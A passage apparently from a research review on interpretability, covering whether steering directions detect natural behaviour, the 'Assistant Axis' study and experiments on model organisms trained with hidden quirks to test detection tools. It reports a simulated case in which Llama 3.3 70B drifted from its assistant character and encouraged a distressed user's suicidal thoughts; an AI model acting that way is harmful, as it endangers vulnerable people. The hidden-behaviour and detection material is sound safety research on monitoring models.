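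A direction that steers a model successfully may not detect natural cases, so detection has to be tested separately. Bajwa and Poesio found that steering can work best at a much earlier layer than detection does. They also found that one kind of probe was better at detecting high-stakes requests and another was better at steering, while for sycophancy the pattern was reversed.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, provide better evidence that a direction derived from prompted roles can track uninstructed behaviour. They gave three models system prompts for 275 roles, such as consultant and ghost, and used a judge to discard responses that didn't express the role. They then subtracted the average of the role activations from the activations of the model's normal behaviour to get an "Assistant Axis", which measures how far a model has moved from its usual helpful character.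 Steering away from the Assistant end made models more willing to take on other identities, and steering further often produced a mystical, theatrical style.

The team then measured the models' positions on the axis during conversations with no request to play a role. Coding and other bounded tasks kept the models close to their normal state. The models moved away from that state when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own workings. In one conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted along the axis and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within their normal range prevented this.

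A direction built from instructed behaviour can therefore detect an uninstructed change. But the axis is built from hundreds of roles, so the peculiarities of any one prompt largely average out, and it measures a broad departure from the model's normal character. A model can flatter a user or leave out a fact while remaining a recognisable assistant, and its position on the axis might not change at all. Persona vectors for single flaws need to be tested separately on natural examples.

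### Model organisms made in different ways

Researchers also use model organisms to test whether their tools can discover a hidden behaviour from activations. These organisms need to be more realistic than the prompted ones in Bloom's test, which only had to behave differently from the normal model. If creating an organism leaves obvious internal traces, a tool can succeed by finding those traces instead of the behaviour.

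Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (*The Model Organism Lottery*, 2026) measured how much the training method matters. They trained 61 small models to show one of three harmless quirks: treating false advice about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or mentioning submarines when the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. They collected these descriptions on prompts unrelated to the quirk, then had another model try to identify the quirk from them.

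Success varied widely between training methods, and the ranking of methods often changed with the quirk, the tool and the underlying model. The most realistic method mixed the quirk into a stage of the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. Its organisms were usually among the hardest to interpret with activation oracles and steering. Organisms trained on another organism's outputs were also hard to interpret. The activation oracle identified the quirk in them 16.3% of the time, compared with an average of 41.1% for all organisms trained directly and 10.8% for those made with the most realistic method.

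Greater realism doesn't make every tool less successful, though. *How to train your model organism* reanalysed 19 of these organisms with the logit lens, which translates activations into likely words, and found that it worked better on organisms that had kept more of the original model's general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). Testing on a damaged organism can therefore understate how well a tool works, while testing on one with conspicuous traces can overstate it.

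Szablewski and colleagues also made six organisms with a prompt alone. These were among the easiest for the activation oracle to interpret. This may be partly because they showed their quirks in 1.5% to 12.5% of responses to unrelated prompts, compared with an average of 0.14% for the trained organisms. Another likely reason is that the instruction could still affect the activations for everything that followed, even though the team left the instruction's tokens out of the analysis.

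The students of these prompted organisms complicate that explanation. They learned only from the organisms' answers, without the instruction, yet the oracle also identified their quirks unusually easily. Some students also showed the quirk on unrelated prompts or revealed it in their ordinary output, which confounds the comparison. Still, text written under an instruction may carry traces strong enough to shape the internal state of a model trained on it. Removing the persona prompt from a training set may therefore not remove its influence on a probe or model trained on the outputs.
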